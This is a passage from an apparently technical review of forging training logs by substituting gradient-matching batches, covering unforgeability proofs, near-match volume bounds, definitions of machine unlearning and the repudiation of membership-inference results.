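They tried every possible batch for some tiny problems with four-pixel images and three classes. For each setting, they picked one batch and compared its gradient with those of all other batches of the same size. They did this for logistic regression and for a network with ten hidden units. The table lists the largest completed search for each number of allowed pixel values.

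| Allowed values per pixel | Batch size | Possible batches | Exact match found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1,712,304 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 2,362,041 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 294,528 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 1,756,875 | No |
| 6 | 2 | 7,556,328 | No |

The searches quickly become too large. With all 256 pixel values, even two-pixel images in batches of two allow about 19 billion batches.

We can infer little about realistic problems from these results, because there were far fewer batches than possible gradients. Numbering all 7,556,328 batches takes only 23 bits, while the gradient for the logistic regression model's 12 weights takes up 384 bits in float32, so a match would have been a remarkable coincidence.

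For large batches of real images, the comparison goes the other way. An MNIST image has 784 pixels of 8 bits each, so a batch of 1,000 has about 6.3 million bits. LeNet-5's gradient has 61,706 numbers of 32 bits each, or about 2 million bits. There are far more legitimate batches than possible float32 gradients, so some different batches must produce bit-for-bit identical gradients. Nearly all legitimate batches share their gradient with another batch, because the number of batches with a unique gradient can't exceed the number of possible gradients. Legitimate batches begin to outnumber possible gradients at a little over 300 images per batch.

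This result concerns rounded gradients, not mathematical equality, but a zero-tolerance checker checks only for identical bits. The result still helps a forger very little. Nearly all valid images are random static, so a particular batch of handwritten digits might have no match, and any match it did have would probably look like static. The argument also doesn't help anyone find a match. Cryptographic hash functions are a similar case. They turn long files into short codes, so some different files must share a code, but finding two that do can be practically impossible. Nobody has proved that finding matching gradients is as hard.

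### Ruling out a substitute from the existing data

An owner who wants plausible images would rather take them from the dataset, but this leaves far fewer possible batches. Specifying a batch of 1,000 from MNIST's 60,000 training images takes only about 7,300 bits, compared with 2 million for the gradient. An exact match would therefore be very surprising unless the dataset contains duplicates.

In *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, Baluta (2023) initially considered turning this kind of counting into a proof. That would require a formula for how gradients are distributed, and none fitted. The gradients of one LeNet-5 parameter looked roughly lognormal (bell-shaped after taking logarithms) but failed a standard statistical test for that distribution. Baluta instead used algebra in the thesis, which includes the unforgeability work published with Nikolic and colleagues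 the same year.

Let g₁ to gₘ be the gradients of all m examples in the dataset at one checkpoint. For each example, let zᵢ be 1 if it appears only in the recorded batch, −1 if it appears only in the substitute, and 0 if it appears in both or neither. The two batches have the same average gradient exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, g_i = 0$$

If all zeros is the only combination of −1, 0 and 1 that satisfies this equation, no other batch from the dataset can produce exactly the recorded step.

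If the examples' gradients are linearly independent, two different batches can't give the same gradient. Linear independence means that no combination of the gradients gives zero unless every coefficient is zero, which is a stronger condition than necessary. For example, the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 5) are not independent, because three times the first plus five times the second equals the third. But if the coefficients can only be −1, 0 or 1, no combination of these gradients gives zero unless every coefficient is zero.

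Trying every choice of coefficients is infeasible, so Baluta's test checks whether the least significant bits of the gradients form a matrix of full rank. When the gradients are written in whole-number units, these bits show which entries are odd. The coefficients 1 and −1 are both odd, so adding a gradient and subtracting it have the same effect on which entries of the total are odd. If the matrix has full rank, the total of any non-empty selection of gradients has at least one odd entry, so it cannot be zero. For the gradients (3, 4) and (2, 5), the first entry of the total is odd if the selection includes the first gradient, and the second entry is odd if it includes the second.

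Baluta tested 25 checkpoints of LeNet-5 on MNIST, 25 of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 5 of a small VGG network on CIFAR-10, all with 26 bits of precision. None had an exact substitute. The test averaged about 21 minutes per checkpoint for networks with millions of parameters. It also gave a definite answer for LeNet-5 at lower precision.

Thudi and colleagues had called similar checkpoints forgeable, but the findings do not conflict. They accepted substitutes that came close, while Baluta requires equality.

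### Limits of the proof

A failed test does not show that a substitute exists. In the example with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 5), adding all three gives (4, 6), which has no odd entries, so the test is inconclusive even though no exact match is possible. The test also needs at least as many parameters as examples, because a matrix cannot have more independent columns than rows. LeNet-5 barely meets this requirement for the full MNIST training set, with 61,706 parameters and 60,000 images. Finally, the test requires computing every example's gradient at each checkpoint tested, which is about as much work as an epoch of training.

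If two examples have the same gradient, setting one coefficient to 1 and the other to −1 gives zero, so the test fails. It should fail, because the owner can swap the two examples freely. *zkUnlearner* calls such an example a gradient replica and notes that it makes forging highly effective however the trainer draws the batches. It proposes flagging examples that are suspiciously close to one another. In a fully connected network with non-zero error signals, an exact replica must be a copy of the example with the same label, so swapping it in hides whose record the trainer used but not what the record contained.

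Baluta's result also applies only to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. With floating-point rounding, even a reshuffled copy of the same batch might give a different update, so Baluta treats exact forgery as undefined for floating-point numbers. But most training uses floating-point numbers, and converting the gradients to fixed point can make equal sums differ. For example, 0.4 + 0.4 equals 0.8 + 0, but if each number is first rounded to a whole number, the sums become 0 and 1. A checkpoint could therefore pass the test even though two batches in the dataset have mathematically equal gradients.

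Suliman and colleagues raise the different objection that the owner may use data from outside the dataset. The proof does not cover invented examples, such as those that solve the perturbation equations.

The proof also covers one step at a time. Baluta notes that the whole log is unforgeable if even one step has no substitute. But an owner who wants to hide one example changes only the batches that used it, so the step without a substitute must be one of those.

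The result matters only to a checker who accepts no error. Baluta defends that standard by showing that small differences grow. When Baluta replaced the real checkpoint with an approximate substitute's result and continued training, the final model was different. But a checker who restarts from each recorded checkpoint never sees this growth, and honest reruns also diverge. In Baluta's experiments, adding the same numbers in a different order caused differences of about 10⁻¹⁴, which led to visibly different models within five epochs.

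## How rare are data points with a matching gradient?

A checker who allows for hardware noise accepts near matches as well as exact ones, which gives a forger more data to choose from. Dixit and colleagues estimated how much more by bounding the share of all possible data points, including ones nobody has collected, that have a gradient close to that of a chosen example. For simple models the share is tiny. They conclude that a forger would have to use unusual data that a checker could detect, but this doesn't follow from the share being tiny.

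### The near-match set

Take an example with input x and label y, and keep the parameters θ fixed. Its near-match set contains every input z and label t that satisfy

$$\lVert \nabla \ell_{(x,y)}(\theta) - \nabla \ell_{(z,t)}(\theta) \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Here ε limits the difference between two gradients, not the distance between parameters.

Dixit and colleagues quantify the size of this set by its Lebesgue measure, which extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. An input with d features, together with its label, is a point in d + 1 dimensions. A set can contain infinitely many points and still have zero volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area.

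### Exact matches in linear regression

The simplest case is linear regression without a bias term. The model predicts wᵀx, and the gradient of half the squared error is (wᵀx − y)x, the amount of overshoot times the input. A second example matches exactly when

$$(w^T z - t)\,z = (w^T x - y)\,x$$

If the gradient isn't zero, z must be parallel to x, so z = αx for some number α. The label must then make the overshoot 1/α times the original. The table shows some exact matches for x = (2, 1) and y = 1 when w = (1, 0).

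| α | Input | Prediction | Label | Overshoot | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | (2, 1) |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 2 | (2, 1) |
| −1 | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 | −1 | (2, 1) |

The forger can choose only α, so the exact matches form two curves with zero volume, one for positive α and one for negative α. With a bias term, as in the straight-line model, only the original example matches.

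### Near matches in linear regression

Near matches form a thin region around the curves. Dixit and colleagues consider only inputs of length up to R and labels between −R and R, so that the total volume is finite and they can calculate what fraction of it this region occupies.

For a given input z, changing the label moves the gradient along a straight line. The labels that bring it within ε of the target cover an interval of length at most 2ε/‖z‖. The average of 1/‖z‖ over all allowed inputs is d/((d − 1)R). Multiplying this by 2ε and dividing by the full range of labels, 2R, gives the bound for d of at least 2:

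$$\text{near-match share} \le \frac{d}{d-1}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{R^2}$$

With 784 features, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, at most about one point in 10,000 is a near match. With R = 100, the upper bound drops to about one in a million. The larger region still contains every near match from the smaller one, but it also contains more data that doesn't match, much of which may be unrealistic. The share of near matches is therefore informative only if the region roughly covers the realistic data.

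This bound also doesn't account for direction. A near match must point in almost the same direction as x or almost the opposite direction. If φ is the angle between the line along x and the line along the near match, and A is the length of the target gradient, then sin φ can be at most ε/A. The table gives the share of all directions that meet this condition.

| Features d | ε = A/2 | ε = A/10 |
|---|---|---|
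| 2 | 33% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784 | about 10⁻²³⁷ | about 10⁻⁷⁸⁵ |

Nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to any given direction, so even a loose tolerance rules out almost all of them. Dixit and colleagues use this to prove a sharper bound, proportional to ε^d, that holds when ε is at most half of A. One factor of ε comes from the label and the other d − 1 come from the direction.

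If ε is at least as large as A, a matching gradient can point in any direction, and only the weaker bound applies. This happens with examples that the model already fits well, because their gradients are short. The sharper result therefore doesn't help with these examples, which are usually the easiest to replace.

### Neural networks

Dixit and colleagues prove similar bounds for a network with one layer of ReLU units, again proportional to ε or ε^d. The proof treats each combination of active and inactive units separately and adds up the results. A network with 100 units and 784 input features can have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. The weaker bound is multiplied by this number, so it is far above 100% at any realistic tolerance.

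The bound also requires ε to be smaller than the length of the target gradient, a condition that the published statement leaves out. If an input leaves every unit inactive, its gradient is zero whatever its label. When the target gradient has length at most ε, all such inputs are near matches. In a network with a single unit, they make up half of all inputs, however small ε is.

The sharper bound requires the target example to produce a non-zero gradient in every hidden unit, which excludes any example that leaves even one unit inactive.

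### The general bound

For smooth loss functions in general, the volume of the near-match set is at most

$$C\,\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where C doesn't depend on ε and d now counts every number that the forger can change, including the label. To see what r counts, imagine changing a data point slightly in each possible direction. The gradient changes quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others. At every point in the region, at most r independent directions change the gradient more slowly than a fixed rate, γ. A forger can move a long way in a slow direction without spoiling the match, so a larger r means a weaker bound.

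The paper's abstract calls r a nullity, which normally counts only directions that don't change the gradient at all. The theorem needs the broader count of slow directions, and Dixit and colleagues define r as that count in the abstract for a May 2026 talk.

The exponent (d − r)/2 comes from covering the set of near matches with small balls of radius proportional to √ε. Within each ball, near matches can differ by about √ε in a slow direction but only about ε in a fast one, so they occupy a volume of at most about ε^(d−r/2). Covering the set takes up to about ε^(−d/2) balls, so its total volume is at most about ε^((d−r)/2).

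For linear regression, r is at most 2. With 784 features and a label, the general bound has an exponent of 391.5, compared with 784 in the sharper bound for this model. Halving ε still divides the general bound by about 10¹¹⁸.

But C can be very large. Dixit and colleagues consider a linear regression where the inputs fill a unit cube and the labels fill a unit interval. With 784 features and γ = 1, their formula gives a bound smaller than the whole region only when ε is below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Above that, it guarantees nothing. The calculation also excludes every data point with a prediction error below γ, so it again leaves out well-fitted points.

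The evidence for neural networks is weaker. For one-layer networks with smooth units, Dixit and colleagues show only that at least one direction is fast. This guarantees an exponent of ½, so making ε 100 times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of only 10. The true exponent may be much higher, but they don't prove it. Their smoothness argument also covers deeper networks with leaky ReLU units, which pass on a small signal where ordinary ReLU units output zero. The argument fails for ordinary ReLU units.

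The number of parameters also limits the exponent. A model with n parameters has a gradient with n entries, so at most n independent directions in the data can change it. If the data has more than n dimensions, the exponent can't exceed n/2. Small models should therefore have larger near-match sets.

### Replacing several examples

A forger who can replace m examples in a batch at once has md numbers to choose. The exponent becomes (md − r)/2, where r counts the slow directions among all the combined changes. Since r grows along with md, replacing more examples does not necessarily raise the exponent. If we know only the number of slow directions for one example, the guaranteed exponent is the same for m examples as for one.

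When the replaced images have more pixels in total (md) than the model has parameters, some combined changes to those pixels must leave the average gradient the same, at least to a first approximation. For LeNet-5, with 61,706 parameters and 784-pixel images, this happens when at least 79 images are replaced. The near-match set can still have a tiny volume, because 79 images span a space of 61,936 dimensions, and a set that is narrow in many of those dimensions fills very little of the space.

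### From volume to probability

A small volume doesn't guarantee a small probability, because real data may be concentrated in exactly that volume. Dixit and colleagues therefore assume that the data has a probability density that is positive everywhere and doesn't vary too sharply within a region K, and that data far outside K is very rare. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the probability that a random data point is a near match is then at most

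$$e^{L\,\mathrm{diam}(K)} \times (\text{near-match share of } K) + (\text{allowance for data outside } K)$$

where diam(K) is the largest distance between two points in K and L limits how fast the logarithm of the density changes. The exponential factor is at least as large as the ratio between the highest and lowest densities in K. If realistic images were 10¹⁰⁰ times as dense as random static, for example, the factor would be at least 10¹⁰⁰. The allowance for outside data doesn't depend on ε at all, so reducing the tolerance for a fixed K never brings the whole bound down to zero.

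Natural images may not have such a density, because they may lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A near-match set with a small volume could then still contain much of the data. For example, suppose all the data lies on the diagonal of a unit square, and the near-match set is the strip within 0.001 of that diagonal. The strip covers less than 0.3% of the square but contains all the data.

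Dixit and colleagues conjecture that their results extend to smooth surfaces and leave the proof to future work. If they are right, the exponent would depend on the dimension of the surface. It would be 10 for a 20-dimensional surface with no slow directions, compared with 392 for 784 pixels. Near matches could still be rare, but much less rare than the pixel count suggests.

### Does rarity make forged data detectable?

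A data point with a matching gradient can look as ordinary as the original. In the linear regression example, α = 1.01 gives the input (2.02, 1.01) and a label of about 1.03, and the gradient matches exactly. Dixit and colleagues argue that a forger would have to use "highly atypical data points", which a statistical test on the claimed batches could identify, but this confuses the volume of the near matches with their location. The exact matches form a set of zero volume, but any single data point also has zero volume, including those actually used in training.

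A forger can also construct a match even when random sampling is unlikely to find one. In the linear regression example, the forger can calculate a match directly from the formula for α. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a forger can construct matches by solving the equations, and that their probability bounds concern random sampling. A constructed point might look strange, especially if it has to differ greatly from the original or needs an implausible label. Whether it does depends on the model and the data, and can't be determined from the volume of the near-match set alone. Even an odd example could be hard to detect with a statistical test if it is one of a thousand in a batch.

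Many forgers would select existing data rather than construct it. If the substitutes come from the same dataset, as in the algorithm that Kong and colleagues describe, every substitute is a real training example, so a test for atypical data should not reject it.

Rarity does make this forger's task harder, because the dataset is unlikely to contain a close match. If one random data point in a billion were a near match, a dataset of 60,000 would have at most a 0.006% chance of containing one. The forger would have to accept a worse match, and the checker could detect the error by recomputing the step. This agrees with Suliman and colleagues' finding that existing attacks don't produce sufficiently similar gradients. The volume bounds therefore support checking the matching error more than they support looking for strange data.

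### Why large batches can still make matches certain

Thudi and colleagues proved that substitutes become almost certain to exist as the batch size b grows and the tolerance stays fixed. This is compatible with Dixit and colleagues' result that near matches are vanishingly rare, which they derive by keeping the batch size fixed and reducing the tolerance.

If two batches of b examples differ in only one example, their average gradients match within ε when the gradients of the old and new examples differ by at most bε. Suppose the gradients of possible replacements are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1, with the original example's gradient at the centre. The share of replacements that work is then (bε)¹⁰, or 100% once bε reaches 1.

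| Batch size b | ε = 10⁻² | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 100 | 100% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 10⁻²⁰ |

The share eventually reaches 100% in every column as the batch grows, and falls towards zero in every row as the tolerance shrinks. Dixit and colleagues note the first effect, that any data point can replace a single example as the batch size goes to infinity.

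Thudi and colleagues' theorem covers the harder task of replacing the whole batch. The typical difference between two batch averages shrinks only as 1/√b, so how common matches are depends on ε√b instead of εb. Reducing the tolerance ε by a factor of 100 requires batches 10,000 times as large to keep matches equally common, compared with 100 times as large for a single swap.

An owner who forges a log after training can't take either limit, because the log fixes the batch size and hardware noise largely determines the tolerance. In the ten-dimensional example, with a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 100 and a float32 tolerance of 10⁻⁸ on the parameters (ε = 10⁻⁶), the share of data points that would work in a single swap is only 10⁻⁴⁰. With LeNet-5's bfloat16 noise of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ as the tolerance, the share rises to about 1.6%, or more than 900 images in a dataset the size of MNIST. If the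 gradients varied in 100 dimensions instead of ten, that 1.6% would fall to about 10⁻¹⁸. But with batches of 2,000 and the same bfloat16 tolerance, every replacement would work in both 10 and 100 dimensions.

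## Does a matching update show that a model was trained without a data point?

If an owner finds a passable substitute for every batch that contains some example x\*, the owner has a valid log in which x\* never appears. Thudi and colleagues used this possibility in 2021 to argue that unlearning has no meaning at the level of a model's parameters, and Kong and colleagues used it to argue that owners can dispute the results of membership inference. Both arguments infer what the owner did from what could have produced the model, and that inference needs more justification than it seems to.

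### The case against defining unlearning by parameters

Owners have two reasons to avoid retraining. It is expensive, and as Dixit and colleagues point out, even a small change in the data can lead to a qualitatively different model. Many unlearning methods therefore adjust the existing parameters, aiming for a model that retraining without x\* might have produced. Thudi and colleagues object to that aim as follows:

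1. Suppose a model has unlearned x\* if training without x\* could produce its parameters.
2. An owner trains on x\* and keeps the log.
3. The owner replaces every batch that contains x\* with a substitute that passes the checker's test, and leaves the checkpoints alone.
4. The result is a valid log of training without x\*, and it ends at the owner's current parameters.
5. By the definition in step 1, the current model has already unlearned x\*, although the owner has changed nothing.

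The same parameters would then count as both unlearned and not unlearned. Thudi and colleagues conclude that "unlearning" has to refer to the procedure the owner followed. Retraining from scratch is one such procedure, but a log is poor evidence of it because a forged log can look just like a real one. *zkUnlearner* also treats unlearning as a procedure, in which people commit to their datasets in advance and later name the entries they want removed, and the trainer must not secretly add or remove anything else.

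The argument succeeds against the definition in step 1, but step 4 uses "could produce" loosely. Thudi and colleagues say a model could come from a dataset if and only if there is a valid log for it. However, a valid log allows a small error at every step, and a real run on the substitute batches would probably drift to different parameters.

They also go too far in saying that logs "carry no information" about which dataset the owner used. Their theorem shows that forgeable datasets exist, which is enough to rule out a definition that is supposed to work for every dataset. But it doesn't provide a forgery of an ordinary log with small batches, so such a log can still be informative.

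### Possible results and likely results

A model that training could produce may still be one that it almost never produces. Many definitions of unlearning depend on this difference because they compare probabilities over many random training runs. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, give the usual version. For every set of models T, an unlearning method must satisfy

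$$P(\text{unlearned model} \in T) \le e^{\kappa}\, P(\text{retrained model} \in T) + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped. Small values of κ and δ mean that the two procedures give nearly the same distribution of models. (Most papers write ε for κ, but here ε is the checker's tolerance.)

Suppose training with x\* produces a model in some set in half of all runs, while training without x\* does so in one run in a million. Every model in that set is possible without x\*. But if the owner's "unlearning method" is to do nothing, the model is 500,000 times as likely to be in the set as it would be after training without x\*, so κ has to be about 13 when δ is negligible. That is far too large to count as unlearning, and a forged log doesn't change either probability.

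Duplicate data points show the same difference even when the updates match exactly. Thudi and colleagues compare a trained model to a Lego castle built from friends' bricks, and ask whether the builder may leave the castle alone if one friend wants a brick back and another has lent an identical one. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of a photo and the owner must delete one. Replacing the deleted copy with the remaining one gives an exact match at every step where only the deleted copy appeared. But the original model was trained on the photo twice per epoch, and a retrained model would be trained on it once and might fit it less closely. The owner can therefore produce a perfect forgery and still have a model that retraining would be unlikely to produce.

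Nobody can check a definition based on probabilities by looking at one finished model. A checker needs either many runs or a proof about the algorithm, along with evidence that the owner ran that algorithm. Thudi and colleagues make this point about methods with mathematical guarantees, and it holds even if their objection to parameter-based definitions fails.

### Rigging the choice of batches

Thudi and colleagues anticipated the reply about probabilities. They answer it by changing how often training on the reduced dataset draws each sequence of batches, so that the checkpoints have the same distribution as in the original training.

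For example, suppose training on the full dataset can produce three equally likely logs, two of which pass through the same checkpoints. The owner can forge one log to replace those two and another to replace the third, using only a reduced dataset that doesn't contain x\*. If the owner draws the first forged log with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, every sequence of checkpoints is exactly as likely as with the full dataset.

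This requires a forged version of every possible log, but the experiments only covered forging individual steps or single runs. It also replaces ordinary random sampling with probabilities chosen by the owner. To choose them, the owner must know where training *with* x\* would have gone, and then favor batches that imitate it. So x\* still influences the model, because information about it enters through the choice of batches.

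In Shumailov and colleagues' backdoor experiment, a model trained on batches of unaltered images learned to respond strongly to a trigger that appeared in none of its training images. It would be odd to say that the images with the trigger had no effect on that model, even though it never trained on them.

A definition can rule out this argument by fixing the sampling rule. In Alkhatib and colleagues' definition, retraining uses the same algorithm and settings as the original training, but less data. If the original algorithm drew batches uniformly at random, retraining must too. Thudi and colleagues themselves say that a workable definition needs constraints on the training process, so the disagreement is fairly narrow. Their argument shows that a definition must specify how training chooses its batches, a detail many people would have taken for granted.

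### What could have happened and what did

A forged log that passes verification shows only that each training step could have happened without x\*. The owner could still have used x\* at 200 of those steps. Suliman and colleagues describe such a log as creating "two equally valid claims that appear to contradict each other", that the model did and did not train on x\*, but the log does not establish the second claim.

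Someone who asks for data to be deleted may care about whether the model's owner used it and whether it still affects the model. A matching update establishes neither. The owner's storage records might show whether the data was used, even if the parameters can't. Whether the data still affects the model depends on how the model would probably have turned out without it.

Alkhatib and colleagues think both questions are the wrong focus. They think people should prefer a model that trained on their data but comes with a guarantee not to reveal private facts about them over one that never trained on it but may still reveal such facts. Their definition requires the model's outputs to be acceptable on at least a share 1 − α of the data it should keep, and unacceptable on at least a share β of the data it should forget. Acceptable can mean whatever suits the case, such as giving the correct label.

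Retraining a model without certain data does not always have the desired effect. Retraining an ImageNet classifier without a set of images reduced its accuracy on them from 84% to 33%, but when the model output all the plausible labels for an image, the correct one was still almost always among them. An image generator trained on openly licensed pictures could also draw SpongeBob, although its training data did not include him.

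One of their arguments is that forging makes the probability-based definition empty, because an owner could present a convincing proof of unlearning without having unlearned anything. This confuses the definition with the evidence for meeting it. If the two distributions of models differ, the owner has not met the definition, whatever log they present.

Testing outputs avoids the problem of forged logs, since the checker needs only the model and suitable test data. But it doesn't show whether the model was trained without the disputed data, and a model could pass while its owner goes on using that data. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that data-protection law mostly concerns how companies process data, but reply that there are other reasons for unlearning and that separate work on parameters can deal with provenance. Their definition also fits a single record poorly, because a 90% failure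 rate makes sense for a class of images or everything about one person, but not for one photo. Yoon, Jun and No take nearly the opposite position and tie the word "unlearning" to retraining.

### Disputing a membership test

Kong and colleagues consider the owner of a released model who faces a claim, based on membership inference, that x\* was in the training data. The owner responds with a forged log, which Kong and colleagues call a proof of repudiation. They argue that this raises a reasonable doubt, so nobody can "go to court" with a membership test result. Their argument does not apply to a company that tests its own model for leaks before release, because the company already knows what is in its data.

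They count a repudiation as valid if the model from the forged log is close to the original and the membership test gives the same result for both. If the test classifies x\* as training data for a model whose log omits x\*, the owner can say that the test is unreliable.

The table lists the five tests. The last two columns give the share of training examples whose own test result changed between the original model and the forged one, in the worst setting for each dataset. A lower figure is better for the owner.

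| Test | What it examines | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Whether the loss on x\* looks more typical of models trained with it or without it | 0.08% | 0.63% |
| EnhancedMIA | A likelihood ratio, approximated by comparing the loss with a threshold | 0.57% | 5.46% |
| Xent | The loss on x\*, with a separate threshold for each class | 1.30% | 12.4% |
| MEntr | The uncertainty of the prediction, adjusted for whether it is correct | 1.31% | 8.42% |
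| MIDA | Losses on several altered copies of x\* | not used | 7.30% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that owners can repudiate membership for at least 98.8% of MNIST examples and 87.8% of CIFAR-10 examples, though the worst figures in the table would give 98.7% and 87.6%. The highest MNIST figures come from removing 100 examples per log to save computation. With only one removed per log, the answer changed for at most 0.25% of examples.

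These percentages are weaker evidence about the reliability of membership tests than they seem. The owner built the forged model by imitating updates that used x\*, so it closely copies a model trained on x\*, and a good test should give nearly the same answer on both. Showing that the test makes mistakes would require running it on models trained in the ordinary way without x\*.

The percentages also include examples that the test never identified as training data, so the owner has nothing to refute in those cases. If a test identifies 5% of the training examples and its answer changes for 1% of all examples, the changes could affect up to a fifth of the cases in which an owner would need a repudiation.

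Kong and colleagues report better results for the two newest tests, LiRA and EnhancedMIA, with 99.9% of MNIST and 95.7% of CIFAR-10. They consider this important because researchers designed both tests to make few false accusations. But Kong and colleagues set EnhancedMIA's threshold at a 10% false-positive rate and chose LiRA's for the highest overall accuracy. An accuser trying to persuade a court would presumably use a much stricter threshold, which the results don't directly cover.

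### Would the forged log pass, and would it matter?

Suliman and colleagues later measured hardware noise, and their results are a more direct problem for the owner. Kong and colleagues' search replaces whole batches, and a checker who replayed a step with a substitute batch would easily notice the error.

The checker does have to replay a step that originally used the omitted image. Kong and colleagues trained on MNIST for 12,000 steps, and any one image appeared in 20 of them. The forged log leaves that image out, so it doesn't show which 20. A checker who replayed a random 5% of the steps would have about a 64% chance of hitting at least one of the 20. Checking only the largest updates could miss them all.

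An owner who trained in bfloat16 could also keep the other 99 examples in each batch and replace only x\*, because the errors from single replacements were sometimes close to the noise. Repudiation remains technically plausible for such a model.

Even a log that passes may not help the owner much. Suppose a membership test correctly identifies 10% of training examples and wrongly identifies 0.1% of other examples. A positive result is then 100 times as likely if the owner used x\*. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the owner used it rises to 99%. The effect of the log depends on how many owners who did use x\* could produce one that passes:

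| Owners who used x\* and could produce a passing log | Probability that this owner used x\* |
|---|---|
| All | 99% |
| One in ten | 91% |
| One in a hundred | 50% |

The table assumes that an honest owner can always produce a passing log. So the easier it is to forge a log, the less a log helps anyone who presents one. Kong and colleagues say that how the owner made the log is irrelevant because it only has to show that training without x\* was feasible, but that was never really in doubt. The membership test is evidence because its result would be unlikely if the model had been trained without x\*, and showing that such training was feasible doesn't make that result more likely.

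The standard of proof also matters. Kong and colleagues assume that an accuser must prove membership beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. But disputes over privacy and copyright are often civil cases, in which courts usually decide which account is more probable.

An accuser who knows the dataset's exact size can also reject the forged log, because it covers one fewer example than the real dataset. Showing the accuser the log would reveal everyone else's data, so Kong and colleagues suggest a trusted third party, cryptographic proofs that keep the data hidden, or a log built entirely from public data. A public-data log would match less closely, because the owner would have to replace every batch instead of only those with x\*.

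They also mention the reverse case, in which someone accuses an owner of leaving out data about a minority group, and the owner could try to add the missing examples to the log. They didn't test this, but if forging is easy, a log establishes little, since the same owner could "prove" either that an example was in the training data or that it wasn't.

### Examples that are hard to deny

Kong and colleagues expect repudiation to fail for outliers in general. Their impossibility theorem for logistic regression, mentioned earlier, gives a lower limit on the mismatch when each batch contains one example. If all the other examples lie in some subspace Γ (a lower-dimensional flat region through the origin) and x\* lies outside it, the difference between the gradient of x\* and that of any other example xᵢ satisfies

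$$\lVert \nabla \ell(x^*) - \nabla \ell(x_i) \rVert_2 \;\ge\; |p - y| \cdot \operatorname{dist}(x^*, \Gamma)$$

where p is the model's prediction for x\* and y is the correct label. Unless the prediction is perfect, the right-hand side is above zero and no other example gives an exact match.

The theorem applies to very few examples in a large dataset. Images that each lie outside the span of all the others must be linearly independent. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so at most 784 of the 60,000 can meet this condition. The claim about outliers in general is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem.

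The formula also helps to judge when a larger batch makes the mismatch small enough to pass. In the earlier example, where x\* is the only image with ink in one pixel, suppose the prediction error is 0.5 and the ink is at full intensity, so the distance from Γ is 1. With batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, the substitute must miss the next checkpoint by at least 0.01 × 0.5/100 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. This is well above the float32 noise that Suliman and colleagues measured, but below the 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ they found for their small census-data network in bfloat16, so a checker using bfloat16 might have to accept the substitute.

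If outliers are harder to replace, protection from membership inference will be uneven. Kong and colleagues worry that people from minority groups will remain exposed because their data has few close matches in the dataset. The same people would be best able to show that a company had used their data without permission.

### Privacy from similar examples

In 2021, Thudi and colleagues suggested that a training run that is easy to forge might also be private, since it is close to average and may reveal little about the particular examples in it. Their 2023 paper, *Gradients Look Alike*, develops a related idea using probabilities instead of forged logs. It studies a version of SGD that adds noise to each batch's total gradient. This noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing any one example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^κ, plus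 a small δ.

The standard guarantee has to cover the worst possible example in the worst possible dataset. Thudi and colleagues instead calculate a guarantee for a particular example in a particular dataset. In the usual form of the algorithm, adding x\* to a batch shifts the total by exactly its own gradient, g. Under one common measure of how much a single step reveals (Rényi divergence of order 2), their bound simplifies to

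$$\ln\!\left(1 + p^2\left(e^{\lVert g \rVert^2 / s^2} - 1\right)\right)$$

where p is the probability that x\* is in the batch and s is the standard deviation of the noise. With p = 1% and s = 1, a gradient of length 1 gives about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, while a gradient of length 0.1 gives about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Making the gradient ten times shorter therefore reduces the leak about 170 times.

Other examples don't appear in this formula. Examples similar to x\* probably help indirectly, because a model that has learned from them already fits x\* well, so its gradient is small. This agrees with the finding that correctly classified examples had better guarantees, especially late in training.

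The other examples in the batch directly affect how much x\* changes the update if the algorithm divides by the actual number of examples in the batch instead of a fixed number. Adding x\*, with gradient g, to a batch of b examples with average gradient ḡ changes the average by (g − ḡ)/(b + 1), which is close to zero if x\* resembles the rest, even if all the gradients are large. For this version, larger batches improved the privacy guarantees for individual examples, the reverse of the usual pattern. But this version is impractical for private training because its worst case is so bad that the general guarantee would require far more noise.

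Thudi and colleagues tested small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a general guarantee of κ = 10. For some examples, the individual guarantee was more than ten times better. With κ = 10, a result can be up to about 22,000 times as likely with x\* as without it, so the guarantee rules out very little. With κ = 1, it can be at most about 2.7 times as likely. A membership test with a false-positive rate of 1% could then correctly identify x\* as a training point at most about 2.7% of the time.

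This supports much better deniability than a forged log does. The owner can submit the original checkpoints with a dataset that omits x\*, without finding substitute batches. An auditor with no other evidence can't tell whether the owner used x\*, because these checkpoints would have been almost as likely without it. The argument depends on the noise, so it doesn't apply to models trained with ordinary SGD.

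Leaving a model unchanged can sometimes be a legitimate response to a deletion request. If training with and without x\* gives nearly the same distribution of models, the unchanged model already meets the probability-based definition. Thudi and colleagues describe a procedure that adds up the effects of successive requests and retrains once the total exceeds a limit. The procedure currently saves no work, because estimating the guarantee for one example takes several training runs.

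### Tracing behaviour to single examples

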